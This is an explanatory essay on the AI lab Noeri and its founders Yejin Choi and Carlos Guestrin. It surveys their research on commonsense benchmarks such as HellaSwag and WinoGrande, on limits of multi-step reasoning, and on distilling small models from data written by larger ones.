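# The research careers of Noeri's founders, Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin

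## Who the founders are and what Noeri does

Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin are professors of computer science at Stanford University. In 2026 they founded Noeri, an artificial-intelligence lab that they run as co-chief executives. Choi works on natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language, and is known for her research on common sense in machines. Guestrin works on machine learning, the study of programs that improve with data, and is known in large part for software that other people use to build such programs. Noeri launched on 16 November 2026 with $110 million from investors. Its technical bet is that many specialised AIs, which keep improving at their owners' work, can do that work better or more cheaply than one general model. The founders' earlier research bears on some parts of this bet much more directly than on others.

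Menlo Ventures led the funding round, according to Dina (2026) in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*. The other investors were Madrona Venture Group, Kindred Ventures, Wing Venture Capital and NEA, along with Cisco Investments, Nvidia and Snowflake as strategic investors, which have a business interest in the field as well as a financial one. Noeri did not disclose its valuation, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the company the investors bought. Kim (2026) reports in *Noeri AI* that the lab dates from May 2026, which made it about six months old at the time of the round. Venky Ganesan, a partner at Menlo, told the press that Noeri was an extremely rare case of world-class academic research going straight into business use. Ganesan has a stake in that being true, so his remark is best read as the investors' thesis.

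The name is the plural of the Latin *noerus*, "intelligent", and the plural reflects the founders' vision. In their essay on that vision, they argue against a future in which a few companies own one dominant AI. Guestrin says in Dina's report that every company Noeri talks to has to choose between buying the strongest model at a high price and saving money but accepting poorer work. Noeri is not the only company selling a way to avoid that choice. Wheatley (2026), in *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve*, points to Mira Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab, which already offers a cloud service called Tinker for adapting models to particular uses.

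### The terms behind the product

A language model is a program that has learned to predict text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a word. By picking a fragment, adding it to the text and predicting again, it can answer a question, write code or compose a request to another program. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers inside it that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them. During training an algorithm compares the model's predictions with real text and shifts each weight slightly, in whichever direction makes the real text more probable. With $w$ for the weights and $x_1,\dots,x_T$ for the fragments of a passage, the quantity that training drives down is

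$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_w(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

which is large when the model gave low probability to what actually came next.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on data for a particular task. For example, a model first trained on a large part of the internet might be fine-tuned on a hospital's discharge notes. Fine-tuning often minimises the same quantity as the original training, but on the narrower data. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts instead of copying example answers. A person or a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This suits work where somebody can check a result but nobody has written out the ideal way to reach it. The model learns whatever the score rewards, even when the scoring is mistaken.

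An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a database, a search engine or a calculator and reading the results before it continues. Its performance depends on the model's weights, its written instructions, the tools it can use and, where several models share the job, which model takes which step. A company can change the instructions, tools and division of work without training anything, but the weights are harder to access. Some models are open-weight, which means anyone can download, run and further train them, while the developers of closed models keep the weights to themselves and sell access to the models.

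### How the product works

Noeri's system studies a company's data and workflows, then proposes changes to how a task is set up. According to Dina, it may change the instructions, the tools, the model that handles each step and, "where it pays off", the models themselves. Each proposal comes with an explanation, and a person must approve it before it takes effect.

Suppose an insurer runs an agent that reads claim letters and decides which ones need a human assessor. Noeri's system would review old letters, the agent's decisions and staff's later corrections. It might find that the agent keeps misreading one kind of policy, and suggest adding a line to the instructions. It might also suggest a tool that looks up the policy's terms, or a cheaper model for the first rough sorting. If there were enough letters to justify the cost, it might propose fine-tuning a small open-weight model on the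 insurer's files. A manager would see the reasons for each suggestion and accept or reject it.

Noeri's home page, *The plural of intelligence*, presents this as a loop that runs while the agent is in use. The agent works, and the system learns from the outcomes, upgrades tools and models, and looks for further gains. Noeri promises to measure quality and cost on the customer's own traffic rather than on a public benchmark (a standard set of test questions). This makes sense for an insurer, which has little use for a model's score in competition mathematics, but it also makes Noeri's results hard for anyone else to compare. The home page contains no figures from a customer.

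The review step matters because Noeri also advertises AI that improves itself. Human approval is probably a much stronger check on changes to instructions than on changes to a model's weights. A manager can read a new line of instructions and judge whether it makes sense, but nobody can judge a million altered weights by reading them, so the reviewer of a fine-tuned model has to rely on the accompanying explanation and test results. If people must approve every change, the system also can't improve faster than they can review.

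Noeri also says that its system needs little labelled data, meaning examples that people have marked with the right answer. The system is supposed to learn from every task, failure and correction. How well this works must depend on the job. In the insurer's case, if the agent wrongly sends a letter to an assessor, the letter comes back with a correction. But if it wrongly approves a fraudulent claim, the mistake may never be discovered, leaving the system with no recorded failure to learn from.

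Noeri promises that customers keep ownership of their data and of the workflows and models they build, and that its system works with both closed and open-weight models. Ownership is more limited with a closed model. An insurer whose agent runs on one can own the agent's instructions and tools, but the model's developer keeps the weights and can raise the price or withdraw the model. The fuller ownership that the founders write about requires an open-weight model or one trained from scratch.

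Noeri also wants to sell scientists a system that would form hypotheses, run experiments and learn from the results, on problems such as finding new molecules and proteins. The company argues for small models on cost here too, since a search that tries thousands of candidates incurs the cost of running the model each time. The idea for the company came partly from work with scientists. Choi told Bloomberg that a small model built for a Stanford microbiology and immunology team learned to use other models and beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on the team's work. This is a founder's account of one project, and GPT-5 was more than a year old by the launch.

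### Four research aims

The product draws on a research programme that Noeri divides under four verbs:

- *Create* is the attempt to automate the craft of building AI. The lab works on systems that optimise themselves, generate their own training data, put it into a useful order and make their own tools.
- *Own* concerns how little data and computing power a model needs to master a domain. The methods are distillation (training one model to reproduce the outputs or predictions of another), lightweight updates and learning from limited data.
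- *Evolve* is about learning that goes on after a model has gone into use, without loss of what it knew before. The lab studies learning at test time, while the model is working on the problem in front of it, and learning from feedback richer than a bare score.
- *Discover* covers the search for answers that nobody has yet found, through reasoning and through teams of models that propose, test and refine.

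The economics of the technical bet depend most on the aim *Own*. If specialising a model takes a great deal of data and computing, only large customers can afford it, and a general model that spreads its training cost over millions of users will usually be cheaper. *Evolve* is the other half of the claim, that the specialised AIs keep improving. An old difficulty in machine learning is that adjusting weights to fit new examples can overwrite what they encoded before, so an agent may get worse at last year's letters as it improves at this month's.

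### Choi's career

Choi studied computer science and engineering at Seoul National University. In a Stanford HAI interview, *Yejin Choi* (2025), she recalls working as a software developer for Microsoft in Seattle around 2000 and leaving for a doctorate because she wanted "something more risky". Many people advised her against natural language processing, which was not yet popular. She received her PhD from Cornell University in 2010 (*Yejin Choi 0001*, dblp computer science bibliography). Claire Cardie advised her thesis, which was on analyzing opinions in text.

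From Cornell she went to Stony Brook University in New York. There she worked with Jeff Hancock, a researcher on online communication, on a program that detects fake product reviews from their language. The clues were ordinary, such as how often a reviewer uses pronouns, or nouns compared with adverbs. In 2013 she shared the Marr Prize, the best-paper award of a leading computer vision conference.

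Choi later moved to the University of Washington in Seattle. In 2017 her team won the first Alexa Prize, Amazon's contest for programs that hold a conversation. Her Washington home page, *Yejin Choi*, lists her promotion to full professor as effective September 2021 and her appointment to the Wissner-Slivka Chair as 2023. While at Washington, she was also a senior research manager at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, or Ai2, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. In 2022 she received a MacArthur Fellowship, often called the "genius grant", for her work on commonsense reasoning. She saw it as vindication for choosing a problem that others looked down on.

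By the end of 2024, Choi had joined Nvidia, the chip maker that later invested in Noeri, as a senior director. She still held that post on 16 January 2025, when Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI, 2025) announced her appointment as professor and senior fellow. In an accompanying interview, she named two directions for her work at Stanford, small language models and pluralistic alignment, which is the design of AI to reflect the differing values of many people instead of one averaged view. She called existing large language models excessively big, expensive and within reach of only a few technology companies. Noeri's case for small models follows this research agenda, which she had made public sixteen months before the company existed.

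*Time* magazine also included her in its list of the most influential people in AI in 2023 and 2025 (TWIML, *Yejin Choi*), and she received an AI2050 Senior Fellowship in 2024 (Stanford University, *Yejin Choi*). Her Washington page lists eight best-paper or outstanding-paper awards and two test-of-time awards, which go to older papers that remain influential. Noeri's more recent count is more than a dozen paper awards in all.

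### Guestrin's career and the years at Washington

Guestrin began his career at Stanford and moved to Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Washington and Apple before returning to Stanford, where he is now a professor and directs the Stanford AI Lab. He co-created XGBoost, a widely used program for making predictions from tables of data, and co-founded Turi, a machine-learning company that Apple bought in 2016. He then led machine learning and AI at Apple. Noeri says it is his seventh startup and credits him with 16 best-paper and test-of-time awards. He is also a member of the National Academy of Engineering.

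Both founders worked at the University of Washington before moving to Stanford, and Wheatley writes that they "spent years developing self-improving systems" there. This seems overstated, at least for Choi. Choi's Washington page lists five research interests: language and vision, physical common sense, social common sense, the generation of text and conversation, and AI for social good. The list does not include self-improving systems. When they founded Noeri in May 2026, both worked in Stanford's computer science department, which Choi had joined in January 2025.

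Noeri calls Guestrin's research on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after it has been put to use, "the heart of Noeri". It also links Choi to the product, by presenting her career, with its changes of direction, as an example of continual learning. That comparison is figurative and does not tie any particular result of hers to the product.

### The founding team

Noeri lists seventeen people on its founding team besides Choi and Guestrin, and at least five of them appear as co-authors on Choi's Washington page. Jaehun Jung was the first author of two 2024 papers on distillation, and Ximing Lu worked on both. Jiacheng Liu led a project that searches a trillion fragments of text for exact phrases, and another that uses search to steer what a language model writes. Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, who has long trained language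 agents by reinforcement learning, wrote with Choi about merging the weights of separately trained models to suit one user's preferences. Danqi Chen has a weaker connection to Choi, since the paper they share on that page is a survey of open problems in AI safety with 42 authors.

Jung's work on distillation is closely related to the *Own* aim, and Ammanabrolu's experience with agents fits a company that sells improvements to them. Both matches are inferences from the researchers' topics, and they are better evidence of the skills Noeri has hired than of the techniques its product uses.

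## Commonsense knowledge and how Choi's group tested machines for it

Commonsense knowledge is what almost every adult knows about everyday objects, events and people without having studied it. If a woman tells a friend that she went to the store, the friend assumes that she left home, that she probably wanted food, that she had some means of paying and that somebody will eat what she bought. Speakers and writers leave such facts out because their audience can infer them, so a program that learns from text seldom sees them stated. Researchers use the term reporting bias for the systematic difference between how often people write about things and how often those things happen. Choi's group at Washington and Ai2 wrote down some of the missing knowledge and built tests to find out how much of it language models had learned anyway.

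### ATOMIC and COMET

In *ATOMIC*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) avoided reporting bias by asking people instead of searching text. They took 24,313 common events from stories, books and other collections, replaced the names with placeholders such as "PersonX", and paid online workers to answer questions about each event. The answers fall into nine kinds of if-then statement. Some concern X, such as why X did it, what X needed to do first, what X will want next and how X will feel, and others concern the people around X. For "X goes to the store", the answers include that X needs to drive there, that X gets food and that others will be fed.

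Up to three workers answered each question in their own words, which produced 877,108 statements. Other workers then checked the statements for a random set of events and judged 86.2% valid. Earlier collections mostly recorded what kind of thing something is, for example that a mango is a fruit. In ConceptNet, one of the best known, only about 1% of entries dealt with causes, motives and the like.

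No list can cover every event. In *COMET*, Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) therefore fine-tuned GPT, a language model OpenAI had released in 2018, on about 710,000 of the ATOMIC statements. Each statement has an event, a relation (for instance "what X wants next") and an answer, and they trained the model to predict only the words of the answer.

COMET could then complete events that nobody had annotated. Given "X starts shopping" and the relation for what X wants next, it produced "to go home", which a human judge accepted. But it wrongly gave "to be mean" as the motive of someone who "spoils somebody rotten", an answer that suits the individual words but not the idiom.

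Workers judged 77.5% of COMET's answers valid when it gave one answer per question, compared with 86.2% of answers written by people. When COMET gave ten answers per question, they judged 56.5% valid, compared with 47.9% for the best model that Sap and colleagues had trained.

Much of this ability came from GPT's original training on ordinary text. A version trained from random weights on ATOMIC alone scored only 49.5% on the ten-answer test. In a second experiment, on ConceptNet, the only training statement about mangoes was that people use them for salsa. COMET still completed "mango is a" with "fruit", while the version without prior training produced "spice". Fine-tuning had therefore drawn out at least some knowledge that the model already had from ordinary text. That is mildly encouraging for Noeri's aim of mastering a domain with little data, though it also favours large general models,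 which are trained on the most text. Choi's group later used a large language model instead of workers to write commonsense statements, and applied a related approach to moral judgements in a system named Delphi.

### HellaSwag, WinoGrande and adversarial filtering

Common sense proved harder to test for than it looked. In 2018 Zellers, Bisk, Schwartz and Choi published *SWAG*, a multiple-choice test in which a model reads a video caption and picks what happens next from four endings. People scored 88%, and the best models scored under 60%. Soon afterwards BERT, a language model from Google, scored above 86%.

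In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) examined how BERT had succeeded on the older test. When they hid the caption and gave BERT only the four endings, it still scored 74.8%, where guessing would give 25%. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, it scored 60.4%. A language model had written the wrong endings, and BERT could usually identify them by their style, with little need for the story's content.

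Their remedy was a stronger version of adversarial filtering, the method that *SWAG* had introduced. It works as follows:

1. A language model (here GPT) writes many wrong endings for each opening passage. The passages came from video captions and from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles.
2. The researchers split the questions at random and train a second model (here BERT) on 80% of them to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
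3. In the other 20%, they replace the wrong endings that BERT spots easily with ones that might fool it.
4. They repeat this with fresh splits until BERT's accuracy stops falling.
5. People go through what is left and remove any "wrong" ending that is in fact plausible.

This left 70,000 questions. One of the wrong endings advises drivers to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds, which is fluent and on topic but absurd to anyone who drives. People scored 95.6%, while the best model, the larger version of BERT, scored 47.3%. BERT scored low partly because the filter was designed to fool it, but older models that played no part in the filtering did even worse.

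*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to pronouns. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too large," "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small," "it" refers to the suitcase. The original test of this kind, the Winograd Schema Challenge, had 273 questions written by experts, and models had reached about 90% on versions of it. Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that the models were using shortcuts. For example, in a sentence about lions eating zebras because "they" are predators, a model could choose "lions" just because that word often appears near "predators."

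Online workers wrote 77,000 new questions, of which 53,000 passed a check by other workers. The filter then discarded whole questions instead of swapping answers. It used a language model to turn each question into a list of numbers, trained 64 very simple classifiers on random samples of those lists, and recorded how often classifiers that hadn't trained on a question got it right. In each round it removed up to 500 of the questions that the classifiers got right at least 75% of the time. A classifier this simple can't reason about the situation in a question, so a question that it keeps answering correctly probably contains a giveaway. In one discarded question, a monkey loved the balls and ignored the blocks because he found "them" exciting. The pleasant word "exciting" gives away the answer because it goes with the thing he loved. In one question that survived, one boy gets up at nine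 and another at six, and the task is to decide which of them has less time before school.

The filter left 12,282 questions. People scored 94.0%. The best model scored 79.1% after training on about 41,000 questions, including many that the filter had rejected.

Models have since scored much higher. OpenAI reported 95.3% on HellaSwag for GPT-4 in 2023, level with people. On WinoGrande, *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5% for GPT-4 and 83.7% for Gemma 2 27B, a much smaller open-weight model from Google. GPT-4 is more than three years old, so its scores understate what current models can do. Zellers and colleagues had estimated that reaching human-level performance on HellaSwag would take over 100,000 years of computing on a single graphics chip, unless algorithms or hardware improved. Both improved, and models closed the gap with people on HellaSwag in about four years.

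It is less clear how much common sense the high scores demonstrate. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) notes that one system had reached 91.2% on WinoGrande "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning", and argues that many of the filtered sentences don't meet the original rules for such questions. Many of HellaSwag's correct endings come from public web pages, so a later model may have been trained on them.

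### The argument that scale leaves gaps

Choi has continued this criticism as models have grown. In an announcement from NeurIPS (2025), a leading machine-learning conference, about her December 2025 lecture, she writes that the best models still show "jagged intelligence", doing well on some very hard tasks but badly on some easy ones. She takes this as a sign that current ways of scaling up may have limits. Her abstract for the University of Toronto's *Distinguished Lecture Series Yejin Choi Stanford University* adds that better reasoning methods can help smaller models close the gap in specific domains, which is close to Noeri's technical bet.

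Her group made its most detailed case for such limits in *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023). Ximing Lu, one of the paper's three first authors, is now on Noeri's founding team. The test problems each consisted of many easy steps: multiplying long numbers, working out from clues who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a row so that no two are neighbours and the total is as large as possible. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger problems.

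Dziri and colleagues then tried to fix this weakness by fine-tuning GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on, but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included fully written-out working. In four-digit by two-digit multiplication, 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one mistake in the working. They concluded that the models were mostly matching pieces of calculation from their training data, without having learned the procedure.

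They added a mathematical argument about why errors build up. If each step goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, and nothing corrects a mistake, the chance of getting through $n$ steps is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. An error rate of 1% leaves a 37% chance of success after 100 steps. Now allow for recovery. Let $s_n$ be the chance of being right after $n$ steps, and let $c$ be the highest chance that a wrong intermediate result gets put right at the next step. Then

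$$s_n \le (1-\varepsilon)\,s_{n-1} + c\,(1-s_{n-1}),$$

and over many steps this limit on $s_n$ settles at $c/(c+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, a recovery chance of 0.1% gives a long-run ceiling of about 9%, while a recovery chance of 20% gives about 95%.

The pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on $c$ being much smaller than $\varepsilon$. That assumption was reasonable for a model that writes out its answer without revising it, but it doesn't fit many newer models, which developers have trained to reason at length and check their work before answering. Dziri and colleagues had recommended adding planning and repeated refinement, and they limited their claim to models used without such help.

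Later progress counts against the broader reading that these models can't manage long chains of exact reasoning. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-assisted proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in a form that lets a computer check every step. The checking matters because a program that rejects each faulty step gives the model a chance to recover from it. But the 2023 weakness still appears when a model has little room to reason, and the best evidence for this is a recent test of easy questions.

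### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 easy questions. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, such as counting mugs in slightly different pictures. Under the strictest score, a model solves a family only if it answers each of the four variants correctly on all four tries. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strictest score.

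| Model | One try | All sixteen | All sixteen: maths and rule-following | All sixteen: vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |

The maths and rule-following questions are the closest here to the problems in *Faith and Fate*, though they are simpler. Gemini 4 Carbon solved 97.5% of these question families every time with high reasoning effort, and 55.1% with low effort. The same change in effort changed its vision score by only three points. Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging their positions, made up 73% of all wrong answers. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

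In 8% of its wrong answers, the model missed a detail that the question had changed, and instead solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. BERT made a similar mistake on HellaSwag, an older test, when it chose endings that shared words with the passage but made no sense.

This supports Choi's description of jagged intelligence better than it supports the claim that scale can't smooth it out. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one slightly older model had got wrong, so the failure rates are higher than in everyday use. People working with only pen and paper got 90.8% of the original questions right, less than the best models score on a single try, and nobody tested whether people could get sixteen right in a row. The gaps are also closing fast. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 54.2% on the strict measure, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4%.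 Outsiders can't tell how much of that gain came from scale and how much from training aimed at such failures.

GPT-6.2 Astra got sixteen tries in a row right 92.4% of the time because its failures cluster on a few questions that it repeatedly gets wrong. If it had failed at random on 2.2% of tries, that figure would have been only about 70%. Clustered failures are easier to find and study than random ones, which helps anyone who wants to repair them.

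### What this work gives Noeri

Noeri does not trace its product to any of these tests, so the link is inferred from similar methods and shared people. Choi's group seems to have brought a habit of finding a specific kind of failure, working out what the model was doing instead, and building data to expose or repair it. Zellers and colleagues proposed that once models had solved HellaSwag, researchers should build another dataset in the same format and see where models fail. Noeri's system for customers follows a similar loop when it analyzes an agent's mistakes and proposes a fix.

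The group's results on how well such repairs work are mixed. Sakaguchi and colleagues found that first training a model on WinoGrande raised its score on COPA, a rather different test of cause and effect, from 86.4% to 90.6%. But when they trained only on the 9,248 training questions that had survived the filter, the model did no better than chance on WinoGrande. Training on a random sample of about 10,000 questions from the full training set, including easy ones, brought its score to 74.7%. A model may therefore learn very little from the hardest questions unless it also trains on easier ones.

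In the multiplication experiment, 1.8 million examples fixed the problem only for the sizes they covered, which suggests a further limit. If an insurer's agent misreads one kind of policy, fine-tuning on corrected letters would probably fix that kind, but it might do little for a policy with more clauses than any in the training data.

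## Training small models on data written by large ones

ATOMIC relied on people paid to write down commonsense knowledge. By 2021 language models wrote well enough to do that job, and Choi's group began using large ones to produce training data for small ones. This is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model. The student is usually smaller and so cheaper to run.

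### Copying probabilities, answers or selected data

The classic method copies the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a large model reads a claim letter and gives a probability of 70% to "routine", 25% to "needs an assessor" and 5% to "fraud". A student that sees only the answer "routine" learns the likeliest label. A student that sees all three numbers also learns that the letter was somewhat doubtful. If $P_t(y)$ and $P_s(y)$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to an answer $y$, training drives down

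$$H(P_t,P_s) = -\sum_y P_t(y)\,\log P_s(y),$$

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. A company may need only a few of the categories that a large model can recognise. For that case Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, propose a method that transfers only the relevant part of the teacher.

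The sum is easy to compute over three labels but impossible over every passage a language model could write, and the developer of a closed model may not reveal its probabilities. Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's written answers avoids both problems. With enough answers drawn at random, this amounts to the same objective, because the more often the teacher gives an answer, the more often it appears in the training data.

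Researchers can also have the teacher write a whole dataset, which they filter before training the student on it, so that the student copies only a selected part of the teacher's behaviour. West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) did this for common sense in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*. The method is "symbolic" because the knowledge passes from teacher to student as text, which people can read and check.

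### A large model writes and a critic selects

West and colleagues worked as follows:

1. They showed GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, ten everyday events at a time from a set of 100, and had it write more. This gave 165,000 events, compared with 6,200 in a later, human-written version of ATOMIC.
2. For each event they generated ten answers on each of seven relations, such as what X needed beforehand or what might prevent the event. A smaller, cheaper version of GPT-3 wrote these. Without duplicates, they came to 6.5 million statements.
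3. Online workers marked 10,000 of the statements as acceptable or not. From 8,000 of these judgements a classifier, the critic, learned to predict whether a person would accept a statement.
4. They discarded the statements that the critic scored lowest. A typical reject had X wearing a shirt as a result of not being able to find it.
5. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model, on the rest.

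Workers then judged samples of the statements, and also the students' answers about events that were not in the training data.

| Training statements | Number | Statements that workers accepted | Student's answers that workers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.6 million | 86.8% | 81.5% |
| GPT-3, no critic | 6.5 million | 78.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-3, moderate critic | 4.4 million | 91.5% | 82.9% |
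| GPT-3, strict critic | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 87.5% |

Filtering with the strict critic removed more than 60% of the machine-written statements, yet the student trained on the rest performed best, so here accuracy mattered more than quantity. The comparison with human data is harder to interpret, because even the strictly filtered set was four times as large as the human-written one. West and colleagues estimate that the 6.5 million machine-written statements cost about $6,000 to generate, compared with $40,000 for the 600,000 written by people.

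Every student in the table also beat GPT-3, whose own answers workers accepted 73.3% of the time. West and colleagues describe the student as 100 times smaller than its teacher, but they are comparing it with the largest GPT-3, which wrote only the events. The smaller version wrote the answers that the student learned from. GPT-3 also had just ten examples in its instructions, while the student had trained on millions. So a small model with heavy training did one narrow job better than a large model with brief instructions, though better instructions might have narrowed the gap. Noeri offers its customers a similar choice between the two approaches.

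### Good training data from a weak model

In *Impossible Distillation for Paraphrasing and Summarization*, Jung, West and colleagues (2023) used GPT-2 XL as their main teacher instead of a strong model. GPT-2 XL cannot paraphrase a sentence on request, but it can continue a text, and when that text is informative enough, many of the possible next sentences mean nearly the same thing.

They had the teacher write a few sentences of context and then 100 alternative next sentences. Pairing each of the 100 with every other gives 9,900 ordered pairs, most of them useless. "I wish to visit there sometime" and "I hate a long flight" could follow the same text, but neither paraphrases the other. Filters keep a pair only if a separate model classifies each sentence as following logically from the other and the two differ enough in words and grammar. A last filter removes near-duplicate pairs so that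 no single context dominates the dataset.

Jung and colleagues fine-tuned a student model with 770 million weights on the approximately 400,000 pairs that survived filtering. They then had the student write its own paraphrases, filtered these the same way, and trained it again, a simple form of self-distillation. On a three-point scale, human raters gave the retrained student 2.55 for keeping the meaning and ChatGPT 2.37. They rated ChatGPT slightly more fluent, at 2.80 to 2.74. A student of the same size trained on ChatGPT's paraphrases scored lower on both measures. Automatic scores were more mixed, with ChatGPT ahead on one of the three test sets.

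The method works because checking a paraphrase is easier than writing one. It still needs a filter that can detect when one sentence follows from another, and that filter is a trained model, so the outside knowledge comes from the filter instead of the teacher.

### Measuring and increasing diversity

A model that writes thousands of examples tends to repeat itself. In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for a measure of this repetition that would predict how well a student model trained on the examples does on unfamiliar problems. Their measure, G-Vendi, compares examples by their gradients, the directions in which training on each example would shift a model's weights. A maths problem about trains and one about bank loans may have similar gradients if the same method solves both. They compute the gradients with a small open-weight model, even when the student is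 a different model.

Let $g_i$ be the gradient for example $i$, scaled to length 1 and compressed to 1,024 numbers. For $N$ examples, form the table $K_{ij} = g_i \cdot g_j / N$ and take its eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, which give the share of the data lying along each independent direction. Then

$$\text{G-Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k \lambda_k \log \lambda_k\Big).$$

The score is roughly the number of different directions in the data. If every example pushes the same way, the score is 1. If half push one way and half push at right angles to that, it is 2. If the split is 90 to 10, it is about 1.4.

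To test the measure, Jung and colleagues generated 1.5 million maths problems, drew subsets of varying diversity, and trained a model on each. They repeated this for a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and trained more than 300 models in all. G-Vendi's rank correlation with scores on unfamiliar benchmarks was about 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement. On maths, a measure based on the meaning of the text reached 0.75. Models trained on 10,000 diverse problems often beat models trained on 100,000 less diverse ones. But on new problems of the same kind as the training data, quantity mattered more than diversity.

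Another experiment showed that generated data can look varied and still be less useful for training. A popular way to vary such data is to have the model write for many imagined people, or personas, such as a nurse or a chess player. Jung and colleagues generated one set of problems from 10,000 example problems and 100 personas, and another from 100 example problems and 10,000 personas. A student trained on 50,000 problems from the first set reached 63% of the score of a model trained on the whole pool. With the same number from the second set, a student reached only 42%, although the meaning-based measure had rated that set slightly more diverse.

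Prismatic Synthesis groups the existing examples by gradient, has a large model write new ones, adds only those that fall into groups with few examples, and repeats. For maths, one open-weight model wrote the problems and another, with 32 billion weights, solved each one three times. The method kept a problem if at least two of the answers agreed, and nobody checked the answers by hand. This produced a million problems with worked solutions. Ordinary generation had stopped helping at between 50,000 and 100,000 problems.

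Fine-tuning on this data raised a maths model with 7 billion weights from 14% to 57% on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition. The model averaged 75.3% over seven tests, compared with 72.8% for R1-7B, a model of the same size that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on output from R1, its model with 671 billion weights. The new model beat R1-7B on six of the seven tests, but had the best score of all the models compared on only four. Jung and colleagues stress that their data came from a generator some 20 times smaller than R1. But DeepSeek had trained that 32-billion-weight solver on R1's output too, so part of the new model's ability still came from a very large model.

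### The objection that imitation copies style

Guestrin worked on *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), an early and famous case of training a small model on a larger one's answers. The team spent less than $600 to fine-tune a 7-billion-weight model from Meta on 52,000 instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model, starting from 175 human-written examples. When the five student authors compared the two models' answers without knowing which model had written them, they preferred Alpaca's 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. Taori and colleagues warned that the test was limited and that Alpaca often made things up. For example, it named Dar es Salaam, rather than Dodoma, as the capital of Tanzania.

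Two months later, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) argued in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that such results were largely an illusion, citing Alpaca among their examples. They fine-tuned models of various sizes on a broad mix of ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, broad imitation lowered a 13-billion-weight model's score from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The share of the model's answers written in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. The model had picked up ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge, and raters with no expertise in the subject often missed the difference.

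The paper's explanation is that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from its original training, and that modest fine-tuning only changes how it uses that knowledge. Starting from a larger model helped far more than adding imitation data. COMET fits this account, since most of its ability came from the text GPT had already been trained on.

In the same experiments, narrow imitation worked where broad imitation had failed. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the 13-billion-weight model on 6,000 generated questions in the style of Natural Questions, its score rose to 27%, most of the way to ChatGPT's. Symbolic knowledge distillation and Impossible Distillation are also narrow, and both use filters that test content, so a confident tone doesn't make a false statement acceptable. Ordinary raters are also good judges of common sense, though not of subjects such as computer science.

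Paraphrasing needs little knowledge, so Impossible Distillation is a fairly easy case. Prismatic Synthesis is a harder one, because a competition answer is right or wrong whatever its style, so style alone can't explain a rise from 14% to 57%. But the student had already specialised in maths, and the million solutions may mainly have taught it to reason at length with abilities it had, which Gudibande and colleagues would have expected to work. The objection applies most strongly to Alpaca, which was broad and trained on data nobody had filtered for truth.

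### The risk of narrowing

Training on model output can also reduce variety. A situation that accounts for one in 10,000 of a teacher's outputs has a 61% chance of being absent from a sample of 5,000, which would leave the student with no example of it. If that student later writes training data for another model, more rare cases can be lost.

In West and colleagues' data, GPT-3 wrote over a million statements about how X would feel, but they contained only about 2,000 different answers. People had written 62,000 such statements with about 12,000 different answers. Across all seven relations, however, the machine-written data was more varied in total than the human-written data, and filtering with the critic raised the proportion of distinct statements from 68% to 80%.

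Prismatic Synthesis counters repetition directly, but it can only keep rare examples that the generator has produced. Its method of checking answers by agreement could also cause errors, because a problem is dropped if the solver gives three different wrong answers and kept with a false answer if the solver gives the same wrong answer twice. Both errors are probably most common on the hardest problems.

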